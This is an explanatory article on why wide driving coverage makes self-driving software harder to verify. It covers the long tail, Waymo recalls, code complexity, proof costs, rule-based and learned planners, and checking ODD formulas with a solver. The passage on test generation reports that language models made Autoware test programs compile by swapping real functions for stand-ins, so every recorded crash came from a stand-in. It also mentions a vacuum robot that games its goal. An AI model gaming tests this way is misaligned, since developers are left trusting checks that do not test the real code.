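# The trade-off between broad driving coverage and verifiable software in self-driving cars

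## Why broad coverage and verifiable software pull against each other

Developers of self-driving cars want wide coverage, meaning that the software handles a broad range of driving situations acceptably, including ones that any single car will rarely meet. They also want verification, meaning evidence that the software does what a written specification requires. Verification works best on small, precisely specified software, but wide coverage tends to make software large and its specification vague. Developers have tried to manage this conflict by writing more rules, restricting where the car drives, replacing rules with learned networks, running a simple checker alongside complex driving software, and relying on evidence from road driving where proof is infeasible.

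A self-driving car normally must not enter an intersection while the light is red. To apply this rule, the software needs only the colour of one lamp. If a police officer stands in the intersection and waves cars through the red light, the software needs much more. It has to detect a person in the road, tell an officer from a pedestrian hailing a friend, and work out whether the gesture is meant for this car or the next lane and whether it means "go" or "stop". It also has to store the instruction, because a bus may block its view of the officer a second later. Even when the officer has waved the car through, the software must still avoid a cyclist who is crossing.

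The passing bus is close to a real case. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled its driving software in November 2026 after a collision. In that collision, a car followed an officer's directions and something then temporarily obstructed the officer. The fault was that cars stopped for a hand signal but did not stay stopped. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts 4,488 affected vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Waymo had finished updating the software two weeks before it announced the recall.

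A verifier can handle part of this easily. Suppose the perception system outputs six yes/no facts: the light is red, a person is in the intersection, the person has authority, the gesture is for this car, the gesture means "go", and the path is clear. A tool can check all 64 combinations to confirm that the car enters on red only when the other five facts hold. But nobody has a mathematical definition of "an officer is waving this car through" in terms of camera pixels, so the tool can't prove that the detector is correct. The specification is also incomplete. Hogan asks in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* what happens if the person directing traffic is not a police officer, or if the detour leads onto a highway where the car may not go. Somebody has to answer such questions before anybody can check the code against the answers.

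### The driving stack and the human driver

The driving stack is all the software between a car's sensors and its steering, throttle and brakes. Perception software turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a description of the road and the objects on it. The planner then chooses a path and speed, and control software converts that choice into steering and braking commands. When an officer waves the car through a red light, perception has to recognise the wave and the planner has to choose to proceed.

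The division is not always this clear. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes using a vision-language model, a large network trained on images and text together, to interpret an officer's hand signals. The model is too slow to control the car, so it supplies hints to a faster system. Some developers go further and train a single end-to-end network to turn sensor data into driving commands. The six facts above may then not exist anywhere a verifier could inspect them.

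Who is responsible for the driving determines how much of this the software must get right. The engineering body SAE International sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human driver supervises throughout and remains responsible, so the human can deal with the officer. At Level 3, the system drives under set conditions, and the human must take over when alerted. At Level 4, where Waymo operates, the system still drives only under set conditions, but no human in the car has to take over. Level 5 removes the conditions. Moving from Level 2 to Level 4 therefore removes the human driver who handled whatever the software could not. Waymo uses the term "false summit" for the idea that improving a driver-assistance system will lead to full autonomy.

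### Specifications, proofs and what they rest on

A specification is a precise statement of what software must do and under which conditions. Verification means showing that the software meets it, by proof, analysis or testing. Formal verification uses mathematical proof and covers every input the specification allows, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. Engineers often cannot prove anything about the software itself when a system is complex. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) note in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* that engineers then prove properties of a simplified model of the system, or run large numbers of simulated tests.

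Validation is the separate job of showing that the specification, and the system built to it, is adequate for real roads. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, put the contrast as two questions: "Did I build the system right?" and "Did I build the right system?" They also give the general form of a verification theorem:

If the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ.

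A car with such a theorem can still cause harm if φ is false on the road that day or if ψ was the wrong requirement. Their example of a wrong ψ is telling a robot vacuum cleaner to pick up as much dirt as possible, which it can do by dumping its dirt and cleaning it up again. A proof can't rule out this kind of mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

The trusted base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. If the proof about red lights takes the six facts as given, perception is in the trusted base, along with the processor and the brakes.

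The car industry's official name for part of φ is the operational design domain, or ODD. This is the set of conditions the developer designed the system for, such as kinds of road, areas, weather and times of day. A developer can change the ODD without changing how the car drives inside it. When Waymo found in 2026 that its cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, it had no finished remedy. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the company tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps as an interim step.

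ISO 26262, the main safety standard for automotive electronics and software, applies to road vehicles whether or not they are autonomous. It defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). To meet the standard, developers must identify the hazards that a malfunction could cause and grade each one by the severity of the harm, how often the situation occurs and how likely a driver is to control it. They must then write software safety requirements that engineers can trace through the design to the tests, with stricter methods for higher grades.

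### The arithmetic of the long tail

An officer at a red light is one of very many situations that are individually rare, but cars regularly encounter one or another of them. Engineers call these situations the long tail.

Suppose a car's software mishandles 10,000 kinds of event, and the car encounters each kind once every 100 million miles on average. It then encounters one of these events every 10,000 miles on average (100 million divided by 10,000). If engineers fix one kind perfectly, the average distance between events rises to about 10,001 miles. A hundred fixes raise it to roughly 10,100 miles, and doubling the original distance takes 5,000 fixes.

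A big fleet could still get through that list. If engineers fixed each kind of surprise the first time any car met it, about 37% of the kinds would remain after 100 million fleet miles, and fewer than 1% after 500 million. A tail with more kinds, each rarer, would be worse. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrated this in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) with two imaginary cars that each meet one dangerous surprise per million miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each arriving every 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing would reveal each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers would fix them all. The second car faces 100,000 kinds, each arriving every 100 billion miles. The same testing would reveal only 1% of them, and fixing those would reduce the rate from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million.

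Koopman's post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never reach acceptable safety. This conclusion is tentative. The two cars have the same accident record at the start, so a developer cannot tell from the record alone which one it has built, and Koopman's slide on the real world has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". Waymo, which had logged more than 200 million driverless miles by August 2026, filed recalls within about a year over school buses, flooded roads, construction zones, closed freeway lanes and hand signals. The recalls are consistent with a long tail but do not establish how heavy it is.

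One reason to expect a heavy tail of rare situations is that familiar things can combine in many ways. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman gives the example of a person holding a pole with a stop sign on it. If the pole is fixed in the ground and the person is just resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross and go. If the person is a construction worker holding up the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it to "slow". Any decent training set contains a person, a pole and a stop sign, but the right behaviour depends on how they are combined. The forum post *What’s Hard About Long Tails?* makes the same point geometrically. A space with many dimensions has exponentially many corners, and patching one doesn't fix the others. Twenty yes/no features of a street scene give more than a million combinations.

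The arithmetic also rests on two optimistic assumptions. The first is that the events are independent, but *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) warns that they can arrive together, triggered by the same weather, date or public event. A power cut, for instance, could put officers at dozens of junctions on one evening. The second is that every fix works. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars passing school buses with flashing red lights, but Claims Journal reports that most of the violations now under investigation came after the company said it had deployed the fix.

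### Stating the trade-off

In the theorem, wider coverage means a weaker φ, because the guarantee has to hold in more environments. A proof for a wider set of environments also covers any narrower set inside it, but not vice versa, so the wider theorem is always at least as strong. Wider coverage usually lengthens ψ too, because rules such as "never enter on red" need exceptions, and the software grows to handle them. For a given amount of verification effort, each gain in coverage therefore tends to leave the developer with more behaviour to check or more reliance on things nobody has checked.

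Broader coverage usually makes software harder to verify, but not always. A general rule such as "slow down when the scene is unfamiliar" covers thousands of rare events and adds very little code. But a car that stops for everything unfamiliar will eventually stop in front of an ambulance, which is unacceptable. So developers add exceptions, which interact with each other, and 10,000 exceptions form nearly 50 million pairs to check.

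Waymo's filings contain at least one clear example of such a clash. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company said its cars drove at speed into freeway construction zones partly because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The school-bus fault may be another example. Cars that had stopped for a bus set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes this defect and then immediately describes features that keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles, including school buses.

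Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, writing about artificial intelligence, had described the general problem about ten years earlier. They cited seL4, an operating-system kernel that its developers had mathematically checked against a formal specification, as evidence of how far software proof had come. They explained that a robot is harder to verify because it works in surroundings its designers only partly know, whereas the correctness of ordinary software is relative to a fixed and known machine. Designers use learning to make up for the missing knowledge, but learning makes verification even harder.

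In their 2016 paper *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Michael Wagner examined what happens to the car industry's usual development process, in which each requirement has a matching test, when no driver is there to catch failures. The difficulties they listed included complex requirements and learned components. They proposed, among other remedies, starting with narrow operating conditions and widening them in stages, and pairing complex driving functions with simpler safety functions.

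The obstacles looked much the same in 2024, when Leahy and colleagues, writing for an IEEE working group, judged that driving situations vary too much for exhaustive testing to be the main method of verification. They also stressed that people expect a driver to act reasonably, but that what is obviously reasonable to a person is very hard to write down as requirements. Even a simple rule, such as stopping ten feet short of a pedestrian, involves three descriptions of the world, one each for what the sensors register, what the planner decides and what the brakes do. Engineers may be able to verify each separately, but combining the results into a claim about the whole car is a further problem.

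### Three meanings of "small"

The advice to keep safety-critical software small can mean keeping lines of code, distinct behaviours, or assumptions about the world to a minimum. In hand-written software the three usually go together, because every new behaviour requires more code and often adds an assumption. For decades, engineers could therefore use "small" loosely without much harm.

Verifying the code of a learned component does not verify its behaviour. The code that runs a neural network may take only a few hundred lines, nearly all multiplication and addition, and an engineer can verify that it calculates correctly. But the network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers, and correct arithmetic is no evidence that it can tell a police officer from a pedestrian. Waymo reports that it replaced many specialised modules, which it calls "modular spaghetti", with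 fewer, larger models because the modules became impossible to maintain. Fewer models leave fewer parts to maintain, but there is no reason to think they leave fewer behaviours to check.

Software can be short and have few behaviours but still depend on many assumptions. The rule "brake if the object ahead is closer than the stopping distance" fits on one line and has two behaviours, braking and not braking. But it works only if perception has reported every object, the reported distances are right and the tyres will grip the road surface. If perception is a large network, that network is part of the rule's trusted base. Any small monitor has the same problem if it gets its picture of the road from the software it is supposed to check.

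The seL4 operating-system kernel is far longer than the one-line braking rule, and proof at that scale takes a lot of work, but the kernel's assumptions concern a processor whose behaviour its makers have documented. The braking rule depends on whether a camera detected a person in dark clothing at night.

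## How rare situations enlarge hand-written driving code

The one-line braking rule stays short because it deals with a single situation. Code for traffic lights can start out equally short:

```
if light is red:    stop
else:               go
```

Two tests check this completely. But the car will ignore an officer who is directing traffic, so an engineer adds that case. A cyclist may still be crossing when the officer waves, so the engineer also puts a check for a clear path ahead of everything else:

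```
if path is blocked:                   stop
else if officer is directing traffic:
    if officer waves this car on:     go
    else:                             stop
else if light is red:                 stop
else:                                 go
```

The order of the lines now matters. If the officer's signal came first, the car would follow a wave straight into the cyclist.

Next, an ambulance comes up from behind with its siren on, and the car should pull over and stop. If the engineer ranks this rule above the officer's signal, the car will ignore an officer who is waving it forward to make room for the ambulance. If the engineer ranks it below, the car may follow the officer's wave into the intersection just as the ambulance swings around it. Because the two rules conflict and either order is wrong in some scenes, the engineer has to write another condition for when an ambulance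 and an officer are both present.

A passing bus can block the car's view of the officer, so the planner also stores the officer's last signal, and the engineer must decide when to discard it. If the planner discards it too early, the car sets off while the officer still wants it to wait, which is roughly the fault behind Waymo's hand-signal recall. If the planner keeps it too long, the car is still waiting after the officer has left.

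Each yes/no condition, sensed or stored, doubles the number of possible combinations. The four conditions in the code above give 16, ten independent conditions give 1,024, and twenty give 1,048,576. A computer can run through a million combinations very quickly, but somebody first has to decide what the car should do in each one. Simulating the driving also takes longer. At 15 seconds per scene, a million scenes amount to about six months of continuous driving, with only one speed and one set of distances for each scene.

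Real conditions are rarely all independent. For example, an absent officer can't wave, so only 12 of the 16 combinations are possible. Engineers can also keep groups of conditions separate. If ten conditions split into two groups of five that never affect each other, each group needs 32 tests, for a total of 64 instead of 1,024. Rare situations tend to break this separation. A rule for ambulances, for instance, affects how the car chooses lanes and how it responds to traffic lights, officers and pedestrians.

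### Cyclomatic complexity

Programmers often measure branching with cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976. To calculate it, draw the code as a graph, with a node for each decision, each action and the exit, and an arrow for each possible step between them. Then:

cyclomatic complexity = arrows − nodes + 2

The longer piece of code above has ten nodes: four decisions, five actions and one exit. Two arrows leave each decision and one leaves each action, for a total of 13 arrows. The complexity is therefore 13 − 10 + 2 = 5. For code built from simple yes/no decisions, the complexity is always the number of decisions plus one, so the original two-line version has a complexity of 2.

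Five tests can run all five routes through the longer code, but they could still miss a serious mistake. Suppose the engineer had wrongly put the officer check above the blocked-path check. That version also has five routes, and a tester might cover them with an officer waving the car on when the path is clear, an officer signalling it to stop, a blocked path with no officer, a red light and a green light. The car would do the right thing in every test. Only an officer waving the car on while a cyclist is in the way would expose the error, and no test included that combination.

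Cyclomatic complexity understates the problem as code grows. Ten yes/no decisions placed one after another have a complexity of only 11 but 1,024 possible routes. McCabe suggested a limit of about ten for a single routine. Developers can meet the limit by cutting a long routine into short ones, which makes the code easier to read but doesn't remove any of the combinations.

### Sha's reliability function

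Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, proposed a formula that connects complexity with reliability. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a lecture based on Sha's slides, derives it from three postulates:

- The more complex a software project is, the harder it is to make reliable, other things being equal.
- Developers fix the obvious bugs quickly, but the last few are much harder to find and fix.
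- Every project has a finite budget.

The proposed function is

R = exp(−kCt/E)

Here R is the probability that the software runs for a time t without failing, C is its complexity, E is the effort developers spend on it, and k is a constant. The failure rate is kC/E, so it is proportional to complexity and inversely proportional to effort.

Suppose a planner has 100 rules, its developers have spent 100 engineer-years on it, and it fails once per 10,000 hours of driving on average. The chance of 1,000 hours without a failure is exp(−0.1), or about 90%. If the developers add another 100 rules and do no further work on reliability, the chance falls to exp(−0.2), or about 82%. To get back to 90%, they need another 100 engineer-years. The formula reflects the second postulate through diminishing returns. The first extra 100 engineer-years halve the failure rate, and halving it again takes another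 200.

The budget postulate doesn't affect the shape of the curve. The lecture uses it to argue against having several teams write separate versions of a program and letting the versions vote. With three versions, each gets a third of the effort. In the example with 100 rules, each version would then have a 74% chance of surviving 1,000 hours. The chance that at least two of the three survive is 83%, compared with 90% for a single version given the whole budget. But if a single version would reach 99%, three versions on the same total budget reach 99.7%, assuming that they fail independently. Under the formula, a single version is better only when its reliability would be below roughly 96%.

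The form of Sha's function is assumed rather than measured. The only claim made for it in the lecture is that it satisfies the first two postulates, which many other functions also do. If most faults came from pairs of rules, for example, the failure rate might grow with the square of the complexity, and twice as many rules would need four times the effort. Complexity, C, has no agreed unit either. The formula helps show how adding rules increases the effort required of a developer, but it can't predict the failure rate of a real car. Sha's remedy, the Simplex architecture, pairs a complex controller with a simple one that can take over.

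### Measurements of real driving code

Waymo and Tesla keep their code private, so researchers have mostly measured two open-source driving stacks, Baidu's Apollo and the Autoware Foundation's Autoware. In 2019 Tabani and colleagues compared Apollo with the software guidelines in ISO 26262. *From Leaderboard to Deployment* (Camara, Adams and Givigi, 2026) reports that they found significant gaps in compliance, above all in modules that relied on deep-learning libraries for graphics processors. Those libraries were not designed for safety-critical use. The finding covers only Apollo, which has changed since 2019.

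Haque, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) give more recent counts for Autoware in *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles*. They analysed 1,857 source files in 185 packages and found 2,749 places where the code tests a condition. They classed 1,375 of these as candidate decision rules relevant to safety, of which 1,161 are in planning, 203 are in control and 11 are elsewhere. This is roughly what one would expect if engineers write down how to handle each situation in the planner, while perception relies mostly on learned numbers. Most of the 1,161 planning rules will never interact, but if just twenty of them apply at the same moment at the same intersection, there are about a million possible combinations of true and false conditions.

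ISO 26262 requires developers to verify each software unit as well as the assembled system (*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, 2026). In *Fine-grained Testing for Autonomous Driving Software* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues ran all of Autoware's official unit tests, which test individual functions in isolation, on a branch with more than 200,000 lines of code. Only 40 of the 103 packages in eight modules had any tests. The perception and sensing modules had none that would run, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the modules' dependence on learned models and sensors.

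Planning code was poorly tested, with tests in only eight of its 21 packages. Within those eight, the tests ran 210 of 1,313 functions, or 16%. When developers did test a planning function that contained branches, their tests ran about 91% of its lines, so the tests were few but fairly thorough. Wang and colleagues found that a branch for handling late messages from a motion sensor was untested because no test had made a message arrive late. Code for a rare situation is easy to leave untested, since testing it means creating the situation first.

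In two studies, language models had trouble writing the missing tests. When Wang and colleagues tried GPT-4o, only 27% of its test files compiled, and a better method of supplying context raised this to 33%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current models. In 2026, Haque and colleagues asked two open-weight models, which they ran locally, to write programs that would feed hostile inputs to 740 places in Autoware. The better model eventually got every program to compile, but often by replacing the real Autoware function with a stand-in. All 37 recorded crashes came from stand-ins. Stronger models might well do better, but a test that compiles and runs can still miss the code it is supposed to test.

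Camara and colleagues ran automatic checking tools on 178 research repositories of perception code from two public leaderboards for 3D object detection. Only 13 of them, or 7.3%, had no critical errors and no high-severity security problems. Larger repositories had more errors. The five without any errors averaged about 5,000 lines, against 23,600 for the rest. A longer program will contain more errors even at the same error rate per line, so this is weaker evidence for keeping code small than it seems. Research code also differs from the code companies put in cars, although companies may start from it.

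These studies show that a real planner contains a great many decisions and that developers had tested a small share of them. Each study measured the code at only one point in time. The 103 packages in one Autoware study and the 185 in the other come from different selections of the code, so they don't show that Autoware grew by 80% in a year. No one counted how many of the 1,161 planning rules exist because of rare situations.

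### What a proof costs

A proof could cover the combinations that tests miss. The best-known large-scale example is the seL4 operating-system kernel. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) report in *Certified Control* that the kernel has about 10,000 lines of code and that its proof has about 200,000 lines, which took 25 to 30 person-years to write. That is one person-year for every 330 to 400 lines of code. Careful development is expensive even without proof. They cite costs of more than $1,000 per line for NASA flight software, compared with $10 to $50 for ordinary software.

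At the rate of the seL4 kernel's proof, verifying 200,000 lines of Autoware would take about 4 million lines of proof and 500 to 600 person-years. The true figure could be much higher, because seL4's developers designed it with proof in mind and Autoware's did not. Developers also have to repair a proof whenever they change the code it covers, and driving software changes all the time. For comparison, Tesla removed some 300,000 lines of hand-written code when it moved to a learned network.

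AI has started to reduce the labour of writing proofs. The seL4 proofs use Isabelle, a program that checks every logical step. Isabelle rejects bad proofs, so engineers can use a language model to write them without trusting the model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a small model (7 billion parameters) on about 200,000 proof steps from seL4, each with a written explanation. They kept the test theorems out of the training data. The model proved 51.67% of 660 important seL4 theorems. The best earlier result was 27.06%, which GPT-4 achieved on a different set of 340 theorems, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable.

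Proving half the theorems is probably less than half the work. Zhang and colleagues gave the model the statement of each theorem, along with relevant definitions and auxiliary results that people had already proved. In a new project, somebody has to work out which theorems to prove and which intermediate results will help. The easier half of the theorems also probably took less than half of the original effort.

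*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that two general-purpose reasoning models failed to prove a seL4 theorem that experts prove in three steps. Both models identified the setting and reasoned for about a minute, but they misused a proof command that is common in the project. The remedy was to run each proposed step through Isabelle and discard any that led to a counterexample or a repeat. *PROMISE* (2026) evaluated proofs of 223 seL4 theorems and counted a proof only if the entire file around it still passed Isabelle's checks.

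The theorems in this work come from an operating-system kernel and, in some further tests by Zhang and colleagues, from cryptography, and none concern vehicle code. The results include no estimate of the labor saved, so nobody can yet say how far the figure of 25 to 30 person-years has fallen. It seems likely to fall a long way, because a 7-billion-parameter model could already prove half of the theorems in the test.

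If AI could eventually write every proof at almost no cost, most of the 500 to 600 person-years of work would be unnecessary, and size alone would no longer make a large planner impractical to verify. But someone would still have to specify the correct behaviour for 1,161 planning decisions, including what to do when an officer and an ambulance are both present.

### How far a small planner gets

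Perhaps a planner doesn't need thousands of rules. A few general ones, well chosen, might cover most of what happens on a road. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed is a good test of this idea, because it is simple and researchers have compared it with learned planners many times. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built it on a formula for following traffic, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which was then more than twenty years old:

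acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

The car's speed is v and its target speed is v₀. The gap to the vehicle ahead is s, and s\* is the gap the car should keep. The engineer chooses the acceleration limit a and the exponent δ. With a = 1 m/s², δ = 4, v₀ = 15 m/s and s\* = 15 m, a car doing 10 m/s with 30 m of free road ahead accelerates at about 0.55 m/s². If the gap closes to 15 m, the car slows gently, at about 0.2 m/s².

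PDM-Closed uses this formula to generate several plans and picks the best:

1. It finds the centre line of the lane along the route.
2. It predicts where everyone else will be by assuming that they keep their present speed and direction.
3. It creates 15 plans, from five target speeds (20% to 100% of the speed limit) and three positions (on the centre line, or a metre to either side).
4. It simulates four seconds of each plan and scores it for safety, progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules.
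5. It follows the plan with the highest score, unless that plan leads to a collision within two seconds, in which case the car brakes hard.

Dauner and colleagues tested PDM-Closed on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each scenario lasts 15 seconds and is scored from 0 to 100, and a serious failure such as causing a crash usually reduces the score to zero. On Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, PDM-Closed scored 92 when the other cars could react to it. The plain traffic-following formula scored 77, and the best learned planner in the comparison scored 72.

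PDM-Closed came close to a perfect score with a small amount of code, but it had some advantages. The simulator gave it a detailed map and the exact position of every object, and PDM-Closed's scoring rules closely resembled the benchmark's own. Most importantly, PDM-Closed cannot change lanes. A planner with that limitation should not come close to a perfect score on a test of everyday driving, so the result is partly evidence that nuPlan's scenarios were easy.

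*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) introduces interPlan, a harder benchmark made by adding obstacles, pedestrians and new destinations to nuPlan scenes. It has 80 scenarios, ten each of eight types, including construction zones, crashed cars, jaywalkers and lane changes in traffic. PDM-Closed, a hand-written planner, scored 92 on nuPlan but only 42 on interPlan. Five learned planners scored lower still on interPlan, from 4 to 25, even though learning is supposed to help with unfamiliar situations.

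PDM-Closed's scores varied widely by scenario type. It scored 74 at edging around parked vehicles, which its one-metre offsets make possible, but 18 at construction zones, 9 at overtaking and 0 at accident sites. It scored 62 on the lane-change scenarios without ever reaching the target lane, because the benchmark gave it credit for driving safely and comfortably in the wrong one.

Hallgarten and colleagues also tried adding a lane-change rule to the plain traffic-following formula. In the lane-change scenarios, the car now reached the right lane 52% of the time instead of never. But the share of runs without a collision fell from 100% to 80%, partly because the rule was based on the false assumption that cars approaching from behind would brake. The overall score stayed at 31 because the benefit and the harm cancelled out.

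Later planners have done better, as the table shows. It combines results from Hallgarten and colleagues and from *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026).

| Planner | How it works | nuPlan Val14 (reactive traffic) | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | rules | 77 | 31 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92 | 42 |
| DTPP | learned | 73 | 25 |
| Diffusion Planner | learned | 82 | 25 |
| FlowDrive | learned | 85 | 37 |
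| GIGAFLOW | learned | 94 | not reported |
| FlowDrive* | learned, with hand-written post-processing | 93 | 44 |
| Mosaic | PDM-Closed and FlowDrive* together | 94 | 54 |

Learned planners have caught up in ordinary traffic. GIGAFLOW, which learned entirely by driving against copies of itself in simulation, passed PDM-Closed on Val14. Results in rare situations are less clear. *ExecDiffuser* (2026), a learned planner from October, beats PDM-Closed on average across six nuPlan tests but scores only 38 on interPlan. *GRID-Planner* (2026), from the same month, reports 57, which would be the best result of all. But it also reports 53 for Diffusion Planner, more than twice the figure in the table, so the two sets of results must come from different test conditions.

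### What happens when the small planner grows

PDM-Closed has grown in the same way as the traffic-light code. In *RAD-LAD*, Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) extended it into a planner called RAD to fix its failures on harder benchmarks. RAD searches for a new route at every step instead of once at the start. It considers neighbouring lanes, including lanes for oncoming traffic, and adds manoeuvres taken from recorded driving. It also rewards plans that end closer to the destination. When something blocks the road, it reduces the penalties for driving on the wrong side or leaving the permitted area. Ghosh and colleagues report the best results of any rule-based planner on interPlan and on a hard subset of nuPlan. They argue that much of the difficulty in these benchmarks is geometric and can be overcome with better lane changing alone.

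The additions make RAD more capable, but they remove a property that was easy to check. Every plan that PDM-Closed generates stays within a metre of the centre line of the car's own lane. A reviewer can confirm this by reading a few lines of code, and on a normal road it means the planner won't choose to drive into oncoming traffic. RAD can use the oncoming lane, and the penalty for doing so shrinks when the software detects a blockage. To show that RAD won't drive into oncoming traffic, a reviewer has to show that it detects blockages correctly, that the remaining penalty is large enough, and that its predictions about oncoming cars are good.

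*REINS* (2026) automates this kind of growth. Its planner keeps a store of driving rules and looks up the ones that fit the current scene. If none fits, a language model proposes a new rule, and the system tests it in simulation and saves it if it passes. By definition, the store never shrinks. As long as the mix of scenes stays the same, the car should need the language model less and less often. Writing rules this way takes little effort, but each new rule can still conflict with the old ones, even if it passes a simulation of one scene.

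Mosaic combines two planners without enlarging either. At every step, PDM-Closed and FlowDrive* each propose a plan. A shared checker rejects any plan that it predicts will cause a collision within two seconds, and a scoring function chooses between those that remain. If the checker rejects both, the car brakes hard, which happened in 0.12% of steps on Val14.

Mosaic, the combination, scored 54 on interPlan, while the two planners scored 44 and 43 on their own. At accident sites, Mosaic scored 30 where both planners had scored zero, presumably because each could handle a part of the manoeuvre where the other would have got stuck. The score for construction zones remained at 18. There were only ten scenarios of each type, so a few lucky runs can change these scores a lot.

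Le Large and colleagues also measured the effect of the checker separately from the effect of using two planners. In its original form, each planner caused 25 collisions on Val14. With the shared checker, which works at all speeds and brakes about twice as hard as the original ones, PDM-Closed alone caused 17, FlowDrive* alone 15, and the two together 16. Without any checker, the pair caused 40. The simple checker therefore produced the safety gain, while having a choice of plans improved the driving in other ways. Of the 16 remaining collisions, they attribute ten to benchmark flaws that no planner could have avoided, and four to noisy object data and the assumption that everyone keeps moving at a constant speed and direction.

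These results on nuPlan and interPlan all rely on the simulator's own record of where objects are. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested whether hand-written planners still work when a network has to find the objects from camera images. The study took UniAD, an end-to-end network whose intermediate outputs people can read, and replaced only its learned planner with each of sixteen textbook planners, none of which had a detailed map. In a simulator that renders realistic camera images, nine of the sixteen scored higher than UniAD's own planner, and the best raised the score from 32 to 42 out of 100. A newer learned model scored 45 on the same scenarios.

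The largest gain was with stationary cars, which UniAD's planner hit in 31 of 80 scenarios and the best textbook planner hit in 13. There was no gain when another car steered towards the vehicle. Look traces this to UniAD's forecasts, which did not anticipate the turn. The textbook planner uses those forecasts to check its path against the predicted position of every car at each moment.

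## Restricting where and when the car may drive

PDM-Closed drove well in ordinary traffic but scored zero at accident sites. Its developers could add rules for accidents, as RAD's developers did for blocked roads, or they could keep the planner small and keep the car away from accidents. Developers write such limits into the car's operational design domain (ODD).

Engineers can write an ODD as a logical formula that is true in some situations and false in all others. Suppose a developer describes each situation by its road (city street, fast road or freeway), its weather (clear, rain, snow or fog), whether it is day or night, whether there is standing water and whether there are roadworks. That gives 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 96 combinations. A cautious ODD might be:

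```
road is not a freeway
AND weather is clear or rain
AND NOT (standing water AND fast road)
AND no roadworks
```

Each line reduces the number of combinations in which somebody has to verify the driving.

| Condition added | Combinations left |
|---|---|
| none | 96 |
| no freeways | 64 |
| no snow or fog | 32 |
| no standing water on fast roads | 24 |
| no roadworks | 12 |

Keeping the car away from roadworks also makes the planner smaller, because it needs no rules for cones, temporary signs or workers with flags. Nobody has to check how those rules would interact with the ones for ambulances.

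The car still has to avoid the 84 excluded combinations. The 32 that involve freeways are easy to avoid, because a map shows where freeways are and the software can plan routes that don't use them. The other 52 involve weather, water or roadworks, which change from hour to hour, so the car needs a forecast, a report from somebody else or its own sensors to avoid them.

### Checking the formula with a solver

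Real ODDs have many more attributes, and engineers can easily write conditions that contradict each other. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that catches these contradictions. Developers often write ODDs in YAML, a plain-text format of indented lists that non-programmers can read. VeriODD translates the lists into formulas in SMT-LIB, a standard language for logic, and passes the formulas to a solver called Z3, which looks for values that make them all true at once. Z3 returns SAT if such values exist and UNSAT if they don't.

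The worked example is a parking assistant with an ODD in three parts:

```
supported   = length > 12 m AND on a curve
unsupported = (surface is puddle OR snow-covered)
              AND (location is on the shoulder
                   OR partly in the car's lane)
allowed     = supported AND NOT unsupported
```

To check that the ODD is consistent, the engineer gives Z3 these formulas alone. If the ODD required a length both above 12 m and below 10 m, Z3 would return UNSAT, because no situation could meet both requirements. To check a particular situation, the engineer adds the current conditions. In the example, the length is 13 m, the place is on a curve, the surface is snow-covered and the location is on the shoulder. These conditions make both the "supported" and "unsupported" parts true, so Z3 returns UNSAT and the assistant may not operate.

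The checking takes little computing time. Rafie and colleagues checked up to 5,000 situations against this small ODD and one with 1,000 variables, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations.

An ODD can be consistent and still be wrong. In the parking example, a snow-covered place away from the shoulder and the lane is allowed, because the exclusion applies only when both the surface and the location are bad. The engineers may have intended this, or they may have written AND where they meant OR, and a Z3 check can't show which.

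Missing sensor data can make the check pass when it shouldn't. Z3 searches for any values that satisfy the constraints, so if the sensors report everything except the road surface, it can choose a dry surface and return SAT. A safer query would search for a possible road surface that puts the car outside its ODD, and the assistant would operate only if none exists. The check would still depend on accurate perception, because Z3 doesn't verify the reported values.

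### Recognising the boundary and stopping

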